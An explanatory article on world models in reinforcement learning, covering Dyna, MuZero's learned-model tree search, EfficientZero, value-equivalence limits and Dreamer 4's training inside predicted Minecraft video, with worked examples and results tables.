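# World models and planning in the training of large AI systems

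## What a world model is and how training can use one

A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment will respond to an action. Its input is what an agent has seen so far and a possible action, such as a robot's camera images and the command to turn left. It predicts what the agent would see next, and often the reward the agent would get. The agent can therefore test an action on the model before taking it in reality. Some large AI systems depend on this, such as MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind that searches through learned predictions before every move. Others have no world model. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, learned to do so from rewards, without a separate predictor of an environment. Using a world model affects how much real experience training needs, and it also means that mistaken predictions can lead the agent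 to choose bad actions.

### The loop of action and reward

The idea of a world model belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns from rewards for its actions. The environment starts in some state, a description of everything that matters about the situation. The agent takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number the agent is trained to increase, and the cycle repeats.

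The agent usually doesn't see the state directly. Instead, it gets an observation, such as a camera frame or a page of text, which can leave out parts of the state. For example, a cup behind a cupboard door is part of the state but doesn't appear in the camera frame. The agent therefore has to rely on its history, which consists of all its observations and actions so far.

A policy is the part of the agent that maps this history to an action. To compare policies, researchers add up the rewards that each one can expect, usually counting later rewards for less. For a policy π that starts in state s, the expected return is

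$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots \mid s\,\right]$$

Here r₁ is the reward for the first action, r₂ for the second, and so on. 𝔼 is the average over all possible outcomes, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 for the third action counts as 8.1. V is the value of the state under that policy. The formula takes the reward as given, but someone has to design it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that a robot's reward may have to combine task success, time, energy and safety.

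### What counts as a world model

In the loop, the environment follows two rules that the agent has no access to. One turns a state and an action into the next state, and the other sets the reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook account, in which a world model is the agent's own estimate of both rules. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as the usual meaning in reinforcement learning and adds that no definition is universally accepted outside that field.

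Many world models predict a latent state instead of a picture or text. A latent state is an internal numerical summary of the situation, which people may be unable to read. Predicting this summary spares the model from predicting details such as every leaf on a tree, but Zhu describes a way it can fail. A model that summarises every situation with the same number will predict its next summary perfectly and be useless for choosing actions.

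A hand-written simulator, such as a physics engine or a chess program's rules, does the same job as a world model, but people write its rules, whereas a world model is learned. This distinction has recently become less clear. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model writes the simulator as program code, and counts that code as a world model too.

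A video generator predicts what comes next, often without taking an action as input. Without one, it averages over whatever the people or machines in its training videos did. If it is trained on dashboard footage, it will show the car braking at a red light, because drivers brake. It can't show what would happen if the car sped up, which is the case a planner needs. Making the video more realistic doesn't fix this. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, warn that strikingly realistic video can still be unreliable for control if the generator fails to track hidden objects or cause and effect. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) excludes models whose only merit is plausible video. A video generator that takes actions as input and predicts their effects correctly can serve as a world model.

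A reward model, which predicts the reward and leaves out the next state, is half of one.

Outside the research literature, people in 2026 use "world model" for almost anything that produces a scene. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI" and sorts the products described this way by whether they output images, states or actions. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company that builds world models, has called the term a buzzword, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). He defines a world model as something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its actions, which is close to the narrow definition.

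### Two routes for a robot

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a room in two ways. The short route crosses a steep ramp. The robot gets over the ramp nine times in ten and earns 10. One time in ten it falls, delivers nothing and needs repairs that cost 20. The long route always earns 8.

An agent with a correct world model can work out which route is better before the robot moves. Leaving discounting aside, the ramp is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 and the long route is worth 8, so the robot takes the long route and nothing breaks. Comparing the predicted outcomes of several possible actions before taking one is called planning.

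Without the predictor, the agent can still keep a running average of what each route has earned, but only by making trips. At first the ramp looks better, since most trips over it earn 10. After n trips with k falls, its average is 10 − 30k/n, which drops below 8 only when the robot has fallen on more than one in fifteen trips. An agent that tries both routes and then follows the better average will keep using the ramp until the robot falls at least once, which on average happens on the tenth trip. If the ramp happens to hold for the first fourteen trips (a 23% chance), one fall won't be enough to make the agent switch. Estimating the ramp's average to within about 1, with the usual 95% confidence, takes about 320 trips, which would break about 32 robots.

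Researchers call the first approach model-based reinforcement learning and the second model-free. A model-free agent learns its policy or value estimates from experience alone, with no separate predictor of the environment. Its policy may still contain predictive knowledge, and some theorists argue that any sufficiently general agent must have a world model in this sense.

The comparison slightly overstates the planner's advantage, because the 10% figure has to be learned from data. If the only possible data are this robot's trips over this ramp, learning the world model will involve just as many falls. Planning reduces falls when the data come from elsewhere, such as the logs of other robots, or when what is learned about ramps applies to every route that has one. The figure also has to be roughly right. If the world model puts the chance of a fall at 5%, the planner will value the ramp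 at 8.5 and send the robot over it every time.

Even with a perfect world model, the planner can't choose between the routes until someone sets the discount factor. Suppose the ramp succeeds or fails on the robot's first action, while the long route's reward comes on its third. At γ = 0.9, the long route's value falls from 8 to 6.48, and the planner takes the ramp instead.

### Three uses

The most direct use of a world model is planning before each action, as the robot did. In longer tasks, the agent predicts the results of many possible action sequences over a fixed number of steps and picks the best one. It then carries out only the first action, observes what happened and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Replanning limits the damage from bad predictions because each new observation corrects the starting point.

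WebDreamer, one of the systems that van Duijn and colleagues describe, does this on websites. A language model proposes some clicks, predicts what each would do to the page and scores the predictions before the agent clicks. This requires computation at every decision, and the agent always needs its world model.

A second use is to train a policy on predicted rollouts, a rollout being a sequence of actions and their results. The classic case is Dyna, which Richard Sutton developed around 1990 and 1991. A Dyna agent alternates between the real environment and its own world model:

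1. It takes a real step and notes the next state and the reward.
2. It updates its policy and its value estimates from that step.
3. It updates its world model: this action, in this state, led there and paid that much.
4. It takes k imagined steps. For each one it picks a state and an action, gets the result from the world model, and updates its policy and values just as it would after a real step.

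Sutton tried this in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, using a maze of 6 by 9 squares. The agent knew nothing of the layout and earned 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Sutton compared k = 0, 10 and 100 imagined steps for each real one, with 100 runs of each. With 100 imagined steps, the agent had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. The first trip taught the agent only that the last square before the goal was a good place to be. Without imagined steps, each later trip extended that knowledge back by one square, so the agent improved much more slowly. With them, the knowledge had spread almost back to the start by halfway through the second trip.

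Sutton then blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The original Dyna agent earned almost no more reward, while two variants with a different learning rule recovered after about 800 steps. In another maze, he left the old path open and added a shortcut. The only agent that found it got a bonus for trying actions it had not tried for a long time. The other agents' world models did not include the shortcut, so they could not discover it through imagined practice.

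Dyna kept its world model in a table, which works for an environment of 54 squares. Later systems used a neural network instead. In 2018, for example, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber had agents practise video games inside a learned model. In this kind of training, the computation happens before the policy is used, so the finished policy can act without consulting predictions.

In the third use, an agent learns to predict as preparation for learning to act. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) trains a language model to predict the results of its own actions, such as the error message a web page shows after the model enters an invalid date. The same network later chooses the actions, and the hope is that knowing their results will help it choose better. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) lists several related methods, including one that rewards the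 model for predictions close to the true next state.

Does the predicting help, or would any extra training do? Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested this on a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy to predict the true next observation. They trained a second copy on mismatched targets, which were real observations from the same environment that belonged to some other step. A third copy got its rewards by coin flip. These are the results on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, with a list of allowed actions in the prompt:

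| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one try | Solved at least once in 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True next observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched targets made the model much worse at predicting, but it kept about nine tenths of the gain in single-try success. Without the list of allowed actions, the copy trained on correct targets did worse than the other two. All three copies wasted far fewer steps going in circles than the untrained model did and weighed alternative actions more often, so much of the benefit seems to come from the training process itself.

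The experiment by Che and colleagues used one small model, and true targets did give the best single-try score in the table. Still, it makes other evidence for the third use harder to interpret. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training a language model to predict environments raised the accuracy of its predictions during tasks from 69.9% to 78.3%, and credits the model's better results to that improvement. But coin flips also raised both prediction and success in Che and colleagues' experiment, so a rise in both doesn't show that one caused the other.

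### When a world model is worth having

The case for a world model is strongest where real experience is dangerous or hard to collect. Physical trials are slow, and even harmless ones wear out a robot's joints. Exploratory actions can damage things, and Zhu notes that many real situations cannot be reset for another attempt.

The outcomes also have to be predictable. They can involve chance, since a world model can predict that a ramp will throw the robot one time in ten. Predictions become less reliable when the agent meets situations unlike those in the training data, or when too much can change at once. Li and colleagues cite single-step accuracy of about 99% in structured text environments such as ALFWorld. Web pages are harder to handle because a page can run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while a click changes only a few elements. Some web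 models therefore predict only the change.

There is little reason to train a model of an environment when the real one is quick and safe to use. For example, a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem in a fraction of a second, as often as training requires, and a wrong answer does no harm. Replacing that program with a learned model could only introduce errors.

When a system's dynamics are known exactly, an agent doesn't need to learn a model of them, but it still needs to plan. An engineer who has a machine's equations and an objective can often use classical control theory to compute good actions directly. A chess program can search ahead using only the rules, though MuZero learned its own predictor for the game.

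## MuZero: searching ahead in a learned model

To search ahead, a program has to predict where each move leads. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), used a simulator that contained the rules. MuZero runs nearly the same search but uses predictions learned from its own play instead of a simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that in all three board games this worked as well as having the rules. MuZero also learned to play Atari video games from the screen.

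### Three learned functions

MuZero consists of three neural networks that learn together:

- The representation function h turns recent observations into a latent state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). In Atari games, its input is the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions.
- The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
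- The prediction function f takes a latent state and returns a policy, meaning a probability for each action, and a value: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

Only the representation function h takes input from the real game. After h has run, MuZero can apply the dynamics function g repeatedly to imagined actions without reconstructing the board.

The latent state only has to contain what the networks need to predict rewards, values and policies, and training doesn't require it to resemble the board or the screen. In *MuZero*, a blog post for general readers, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) compare this to knowing that an umbrella will keep you dry without modelling the raindrops.

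MuZero still gets a little help with the rules, because the environment lists the legal moves in the current position. Deeper in the search it has no such list, but the network learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game.

### One search, step by step

The search builds a tree whose root is the current latent state. Each branch is an action that leads to another latent state. For every action a in a state s, MuZero stores the number of times the search has tried it, N(s,a), the average value found after it, Q(s,a), and the prior, P(s,a), which is the probability the policy network gave it. MuZero runs 800 passes through the tree, called simulations, for each move in a board game and 50 for each move in Atari. Each simulation has three stages.

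1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, the search repeatedly takes the action with the highest score until it reaches one that it has not tried before. The score is

$$\text{score}(a)=Q(s,a)+C\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+N(s,a)},\qquad C=1.25+\log\frac{n+19{,}653}{19{,}652}$$

where n is the number of times the search has tried any action from s.

2. **Expansion.** The dynamics function predicts the reward and latent state that follow the untried action. The prediction function gives the new state a policy and a value, and the search adds it to the tree.

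3. **Backup.** The search goes back along the path to the root. For each action on the path, it adds up the predicted rewards from that action onwards and the value of the new state, with the usual discounting. If the total is G, the new average is (N·Q + G)/(N + 1), and N goes up by one.

The first term of the score favours actions that have turned out well so far. The second favours actions that the policy network recommends, and it shrinks for each action as the search tries that action more often. C grows so slowly with n that it stays close to 1.25 in a search of this size. Since Atari scores can be any size, MuZero also rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1.

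For example, take a one-player puzzle that pays 1 if the player solves it and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. A value is then an estimated chance of success. The player can go left or right, and the policy network gives left a prior of 0.6 and right 0.4. Untried moves have Q = 0. These are the first six simulations, without the rescaling:

| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | First move | Value of the new state | New average for that move |
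|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | left | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | left | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.71 | right | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.23 | right | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.03 | right | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.98 | right | 0.7 | 0.70 |

The two moves tie in the first simulation, so the search picks left, which has the higher prior. In the second, left scores 0.5 + 0.6 × (√1 / 2) × 1.25 = 0.88, so the search goes left again and then tries a further move from there. That leads to a bad position worth 0.1, and left's average falls to 0.3. The untried move, right, then has the higher score, so the search tries it. It leads to a good result, and the search uses the remaining simulations on it.

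MuZero then picks its real move at random, with each move's probability proportional to its visit count raised to the power 1/T. Left has two visits and right has four, so when T is 1 it goes right with probability 2/3. Lowering T favors the most-visited move more strongly. In Atari, T falls from 1 to 0.25 during training, and at 0.25 MuZero would go right 94% of the time. Counts are safer than averages because a single lucky estimate can give a move a high average, but a move collects many visits only if its score stays high.

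### How the search trains the networks

The policy network gave right a probability of 40% before the search, and right received 67% of the visits during it. MuZero saves these visit shares with the rest of the game and later trains the policy network to output 1/3 and 2/3 for this position. Searches after this training start from a better prior and spend more of their simulations on good moves, which produces better training targets.

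The other two targets come at least partly from real play. The predicted reward should match the reward that the environment gave. The value target is

$$z_t=u_{t+1}+\gamma u_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n}+\gamma^{n}\nu_{t+n}$$

where each u is a real reward and ν is the average value found by the search n steps later. In Atari, n is 10. In board games, the target is simply the final result.

In each training step, MuZero encodes a saved position and applies the dynamics function K = 5 times, using the actions that it really took. It compares the predictions at each step with what happened:

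$$\text{loss}=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left(E_k^{\text{reward}}+E_k^{\text{value}}+E_k^{\text{policy}}\right)+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The three terms in the sum are the errors in reward, value and policy at step k. The policy error measures the difference between the network's probabilities and the share of visits each action received in the search. The last term penalizes large network weights θ. Training adjusts all three functions at once to reduce the total.

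The policy target is based on imagined moves, so a mistake in the model can end up in the policy. If going right in the puzzle is really a dead end, the training above will make the policy worse at first. MuZero needs new real games to correct this. It will go right in them and fail, which will lower the value targets.

### Results in 2019 and 2020

For each board game, MuZero played against itself on 1,000 of Google's TPU chips while another 16 trained the networks. The baseline was AlphaZero, which was already stronger than any human. When both programs ran 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go.

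For Atari, researchers use a scale on which random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. MuZero's median score over 57 games was 2,041%, after training on 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play. The best earlier agent, the model-free R2D2, had reached 1,921% with 37.5 billion frames. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the games but failed completely in some, despite its high median. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, MuZero scored 0 points, R2D2 about 2,060 and the human tester 4,753.

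Searching after training helped MuZero a great deal in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues report in the blog post that raising the time per move from 0.1 to 50 seconds added more than 1,000 Elo points, about the gap between a strong amateur and the best professional. MuZero improved with thinking time almost exactly as AlphaZero did with its perfect simulator. In Atari, scores levelled off at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network.

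In Atari, search mattered more during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents that trained with more simulations per move learned faster. When the team replaced MuZero's training objective with a model-free one and removed the search, the agent learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

### Replanning old games

MuZero can also search from positions in old games. This variant, called Reanalyze, encodes a saved observation with the latest network, runs a new search from it and uses the new visit counts as the policy target. The saved observations, actions and rewards don't change. In the puzzle, a search with a better network might spend 90% of its visits on moving right, up from 67% in the first search. The agent's original move doesn't affect this target, because the search also considers the alternatives. The value target is less reliable, since the saved rewards came from an older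 policy.

In the 2019 experiments, 80% of updates used replanned policy targets. With 200 million frames per game, a hundredth of the data in the main experiment, the median score was 731%, compared with 431% for LASER, the best model-free agent with that much data. In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) then varied the share of replanned targets while holding computation fixed. The median score was 1,332% with 2 billion frames, 1,006% with 200 million and 127% with 20 million.

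When trained entirely on recordings of another agent playing 46 Atari games, MuZero did at least as well as that agent in 44 of them. With only 1% of the recordings, however, it lost badly at Pong, scoring −16.2 on a scale from −21 to 21. Another method, designed to underestimate the value of actions, scored 19.3.

When MuZero trains only on recorded games, it has no new games to correct its model's errors, so searching deeply through that model may help little. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) replaced the tree search with a single predicted step. This simpler method scored 43% better on the Atari recordings and reached a normalised score of 150% in one hour, while MuZero needed 17.8 hours.

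### EfficientZero and its successors

Two hundred million frames is still about 925 hours of play. A harder test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about two hours. MuZero does poorly on it. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, argue that rewards, values and policies carry too little information to train a dynamics function on so few examples. Their version, EfficientZero, makes three changes:

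- It encodes the real next observation and trains the dynamics function to predict a latent state close to that encoding. This gives at least several hundred numbers to learn from at each step, instead of one reward.
- It predicts the sum of the rewards over several steps instead of each reward separately. In Pong, it is easy to see that a player will miss the ball and hard to say on exactly which frame the point will be lost.
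- It uses fewer of the saved rewards when a game is old, and fills in the rest of the value target with a new search.

The table compares it with MuZero and later agents. The MuZero figures come from Ye and colleagues' own implementation, and the last three rows come from *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

| Agent | Type | Mean score, Atari 100k | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
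| MuZero | tree search | 56.2% | 22.7% |
| EfficientZero | tree search | 194.3% | 109.0% |
| DreamerV3 | policy trained in imagination | 112.0% | 49.0% |
| BBF | model-free | 224.7% | 91.7% |
| EfficientZero V2 | tree search | 242.8% | 128.6% |

EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the human testers' average with two hours of play. Removing the first change lowered its scores the most, to a mean of 88.1% and a median of 34.0%. Ye and colleagues also trained a decoder to turn latent states back into pictures. It produced recognisable images of the game from predicted states when the agent was trained with the change, but could rebuild only the current frame without it. So a latent state can be useful for choosing moves without containing a recoverable picture of the future, but requiring it to match the next observation helps a lot when data are scarce. BBF's score shows that an agent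 can also learn from little data without a world model.

Other successors extended MuZero's search to new kinds of problems. *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (2023) lists Sampled MuZero, which searches over a sample of actions when the full set is very large; Stochastic MuZero, which adds chance events; and Gumbel MuZero, which can improve the policy with very few simulations. The paper also mentions a commercial use, video compression. EfficientZero V2 combines sampling with the Gumbel method to control simulated robots. It needs 32 imagined states per decision, while TD-MPC2, a planner with similar results, needs 9,216. Wang and colleagues note that EfficientZero V2's lead over other methods shrinks as data become plentiful.

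Recent work has tried to train one network on many tasks. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) first trained an earlier MuZero-style system, UniZero, on eight Atari games at once. It mastered Pong, but its score in the more complex game Seaquest rose and then collapsed. They attribute the collapse to easy games dominating the updates to the shared network. Their replacement, ScaleZero, sends different inputs through different parts of the network. It performed about as well as separate specialist agents on 26 Atari games, 18 simulated control tasks and 4 text adventures.

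*Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, January 2026) gave EfficientZero V2 a latent state with a separate part for each object. On two simulated robot tasks, the modified version matched the original but did not beat it. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) applies MuZero-style planning to exact optimisation, where a solver must decide which variable to split on next.

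Search with a learned model is still an active area of research, but most of the evidence comes from games and simulations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a "historically important branch" of the field. Tree search over text has proved harder than in games, as the developers of DeepSeek-R1 found. EfficientZero V2, ScaleZero and the object-based version also train the model to predict the next latent state, a move away from MuZero's original idea of predicting only rewards, values and policies.

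### Can the model judge an unfamiliar policy?

The theory behind that original idea is called value equivalence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions. A model is equivalent to the real environment if, for every policy π and value function V in those sets and from every state s,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model},\pi}\left[r+\gamma V(s')\mid s\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{real},\pi}\left[r+\gamma V(s')\mid s\right]$$

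Here s′ is the next state. The definition allows the model to be wrong about anything that doesn't change these averages, and about any policy outside the set. For example, a delivery robot that has always taken the long route has no data about the ramp. Its model can match the real averages for the long route while giving any number for the ramp, so a planner can't reliably use it to compare the two.

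*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 20 to 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. When an agent followed its own policy, the model predicted the next few rewards almost perfectly, but errors grew with each further step. Across all possible sequences of four actions (eight for the pole), the model predicted values less accurately for sequences the agent was less likely to take. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also badly wrong about the better policies that the same agents learned later. A model with that fault can't guide a search to a policy much better than the current one.

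Next, He and colleagues ran the search without the policy network, giving every action the same prior. With a perfect model, this kind of search can still find good actions. With MuZero's model, it worked to some extent in the pole task and failed completely in the other two. Restoring the prior helped, and measurements in the pole task showed that it did so by keeping the search closer to familiar actions, where the model's errors were smaller. The prior therefore saves time and also keeps the search away from the model's worst predictions.

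This experiment was a harder test of the model than MuZero's normal search is. He and colleagues replaced the value network with random rollouts of up to 128 predicted steps, although they had trained the models on at most 10. This may partly explain why the results look so much worse than those in Go, where MuZero kept both its prior and its value network and gained from searches far longer than those in training. All three tasks also involved no randomness. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) found that when a model has to represent random outcomes, MuZero's loss favours models with too little variation, even if they get the values wrong.

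He and colleagues suggest that models which also learn to predict observations might cope better with unfamiliar policies, but evidence from Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) is discouraging. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, they took five agents from outside the MuZero family whose world models do learn from images, including DreamerV3. They froze each finished world model and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. In the real game, every new policy did much worse than the original agent. For STORM, the score fell from 18.7 to −21, the lowest possible. The Pong results come from a single training run per agent, but four of the agents showed the same pattern in most of 26 Atari games.

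Lu and colleagues suggest that a world model in ordinary training only has to be accurate in situations close to those the current policy encounters, because new real data keep correcting it. They tested this by freezing the world models partway through training and continuing to train the policies. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as this explanation predicts, but Simulus did not.

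## Dreamer 4: training a policy inside predicted video

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, policies trained inside frozen world models did badly in the real game of Pong. Dreamer 4, an agent from Google DeepMind, also trains its policy inside a frozen world model, but it has mined diamonds in Minecraft without having played the game before the test. Its policy starts as an imitation of human players, and a penalty keeps its behavior close to theirs, whereas the Pong policies started from scratch.

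Minecraft is a game about digging and building in a world made of blocks. To get a diamond, a player first collects wood and makes a wooden pickaxe, then uses it to dig stone for a stone pickaxe. The stone pickaxe can dig iron ore, which the player smelts in a furnace to make an iron pickaxe that can dig diamonds. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used 2,541 hours of recordings that OpenAI had collected from paid players for an earlier agent, VPT. The recordings show the screen at 20 frames per second, along with every key press and mouse movement. Hafner and colleagues ruled out practice in the game itself because they have robots in mind, and a half-trained robot is often unsafe to run. Training has three phases:

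1. A tokenizer learns to compress video frames, and a dynamics model learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions.
2. The dynamics model gets two extra outputs, a policy that copies the human players and a prediction of the reward.
3. The policy improves by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts.

### Compressing and predicting frames

A frame of 640 by 360 pixels contains about 691,000 colour values. The tokenizer reduces them to 8,192 numbers, from which it can rebuild the picture. It is trained to fill in images that have a random share of their patches hidden, up to 90%. Hafner and colleagues found that hiding patches made the predicted videos more consistent.

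The 8,192 numbers are the latent state of one frame. People can decode Dreamer 4's latent states and watch an imagined rollout as a video, whereas MuZero's latent states need not contain a picture.

The dynamics model is a 1.6-billion-parameter transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. It takes in up to 192 compressed frames, or 9.6 seconds of play, together with the actions. If a video has no record of the actions, a learned placeholder replaces them, so the model can also learn from ordinary video.

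### Four steps from noise to a frame

The dynamics model makes each frame by denoising, as many image generators do. In training, it receives a mixture of a real compressed frame z and random noise ε,

$$\tilde z=(1-\tau)\,\varepsilon+\tau z$$

where τ runs from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only the frame), and it learns to recover z. To predict a new frame, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps. A typical model of this kind takes 64 or more steps, and each step means running the whole network. At 64 steps, the baseline that Hafner and colleagues started from produced 0.8 frames per second on one Nvidia H100 chip. Minecraft runs at 20.

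Taking only four steps raised the speed to 9.1 frames per second but made the video much worse. The Fréchet Video Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real video and is lower for better video, rose from 306 to 875. The right direction changes along the way from noise to frame, so a long step in the initial direction ends up in the wrong place.

Dreamer 4 therefore learns to take long steps directly. The network receives the step size as an input and learns to make one long step land where two steps of half the length would have landed. It learns those half-length steps from still shorter ones in the same way, and it learns the shortest steps from real frames. With this method, four steps gave a distance of 329, nearly as good as the result with the original 64 steps.

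At each step, the network predicts the clean frame, ẑ, and moves the current mixture part of the way towards it:

$$\tilde z\;\leftarrow\;\tilde z+\frac{d}{1-\tau}\,(\hat z-\tilde z)$$

With four steps, d is 1/4 and τ takes the values 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The mixture therefore moves a quarter of the way to the predicted frame, then a third of the remaining distance, then half, then all of it. The early predictions can be vague because the network makes a new one at every step.

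Many denoising models predict the difference between the frame and the noise instead of the frame itself. Every number in the noise is random, so the network has to output a lot of fine random detail and gets some of it slightly wrong. These errors do little harm in a single picture, but in a rollout each predicted frame becomes part of the input for the next, so they build up. Clean frames have more regular structure, which Hafner and colleagues think leaves less room for such errors. In tests on 20-second videos, switching the network's output to clean frames barely changed the distance between generated and real video (329 to 326, where lower is better). Also measuring the training error on clean frames reduced the distance to 151.

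Dreamer 4 also adds a little noise to the earlier frames during a rollout, which makes the model less sensitive to small flaws in its own predictions. After several changes to the network's design, the finished model runs at 21 frames per second with a distance of 57. The same design trained to predict differences has a worse distance of 124.

### Adding a policy and a reward

The second phase uses 20 tasks, such as mining a log, crafting planks and using a stone pickaxe. The recordings include a list of game events, so a program can assign a reward at each moment when a player completed a task. Hafner and colleagues add an input to the transformer that identifies the current task, and attach two small networks, called heads, to its output. The policy head learns to predict what the human player did at that moment and over the next eight steps, a method called behavioural cloning. The reward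 head learns to predict the rewards over the same steps.

The task input affects the heads but not the predicted frames. If it affected the frames, the model could learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to mine one, whatever the player does.

Long stretches of the recordings have nothing to do with the 20 tasks. To give the policy more useful examples, half of the training clips show a player completing a task, and the policy copies only those. The dynamics model learns only from the other half, random clips from all the recordings, because the successful clips would make its predictions too optimistic. Suppose 60% of jumps over a lava pit succeed. Players who fall in rarely complete their task, so nearly every jump in the successful clips works. A dynamics model that learned equally from both sets of jumps would put the chance of success at about 80%, and a policy that practised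 inside it would jump too often. The policy can safely copy the successful clips because it is supposed to act like the players who succeeded.

### Practice in imagination

Every imagined rollout starts from a real clip. The policy picks an action, the dynamics model predicts the next frame and the reward head predicts the reward. These steps repeat, and the rollout soon departs from the recording because the policy can act differently from the human. Training now changes only the policy head and a new value head, while the transformer stays frozen. Updating the whole transformer helped slightly but took more computation.

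Many rollouts end before any reward arrives. The value head estimates the rewards that would have followed, so that the policy can still learn from these rollouts. The training target at step t is

$$R_t=r_t+\gamma c_t\left[(1-\lambda)\,v_t+\lambda R_{t+1}\right],\qquad R_T=v_T$$

where r is the predicted reward, v is the value head's estimate and c is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise. T is the last step of the rollout. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the rest of the rollout gets relative to the value estimate. Suppose a rollout ends just as the player is about to finish chopping a log, and the value head rates that last moment at 0.9. With λ = 1 and the discount factor γ at 0.997, the moment ten steps earlier gets a target of 0.997¹⁰ × 0.9 = 0.87, although the rollout contains no reward. The value head can make this estimate because other rollouts did reach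 the log.

The value head extends the horizon by only seconds, though, and getting a diamond takes 20 minutes. At 20 actions per second, a reward 12 seconds away counts about half as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute away counts less than 3% as much. The policy therefore can't learn this way to collect wood for the sake of a diamond. In the test, the researchers handle that part of the planning by giving the agent a list of 25 tasks, which starts with mining 10 logs, crafting 20 planks and making a crafting table, and ends with mining diamonds. Hafner and colleagues leave having the agent find such intermediate goals itself to future work.

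To update the policy, they compare each target R with the value estimate v. If R is higher, the action turned out better than expected and training makes it more likely. If R is lower, training makes it less likely. The size of the difference has no effect, which stops tasks with large rewards from crowding out the others. The full loss is

$$-\frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\ln\pi(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\ln\pi(a\mid s)+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi(\cdot\mid s_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}}(\cdot\mid s_i)\right]$$

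D⁺ contains the steps that went better than expected, and D⁻ contains those that went worse. With α = 0.5, the two sets have equal weight however many steps each contains. The last term, weighted by β = 0.3, is the penalty for departing from human behaviour.

### The penalty for unusual behaviour

The prior in the formula is a frozen copy of the policy from the end of the second phase, when it had only learned to imitate people. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the copy's:

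$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{prior}}(a)}$$

In a situation with two possible actions, a policy might come to choose each half the time. If the human players took the rarer action one time in ten, the divergence is 0.51. If they took it one time in a thousand, the divergence is 2.76. If people split evenly between the two actions and the policy always takes the same one, the divergence is only 0.69. The policy can therefore settle on the best of the things people do, but it is penalized heavily for doing what people almost never do.

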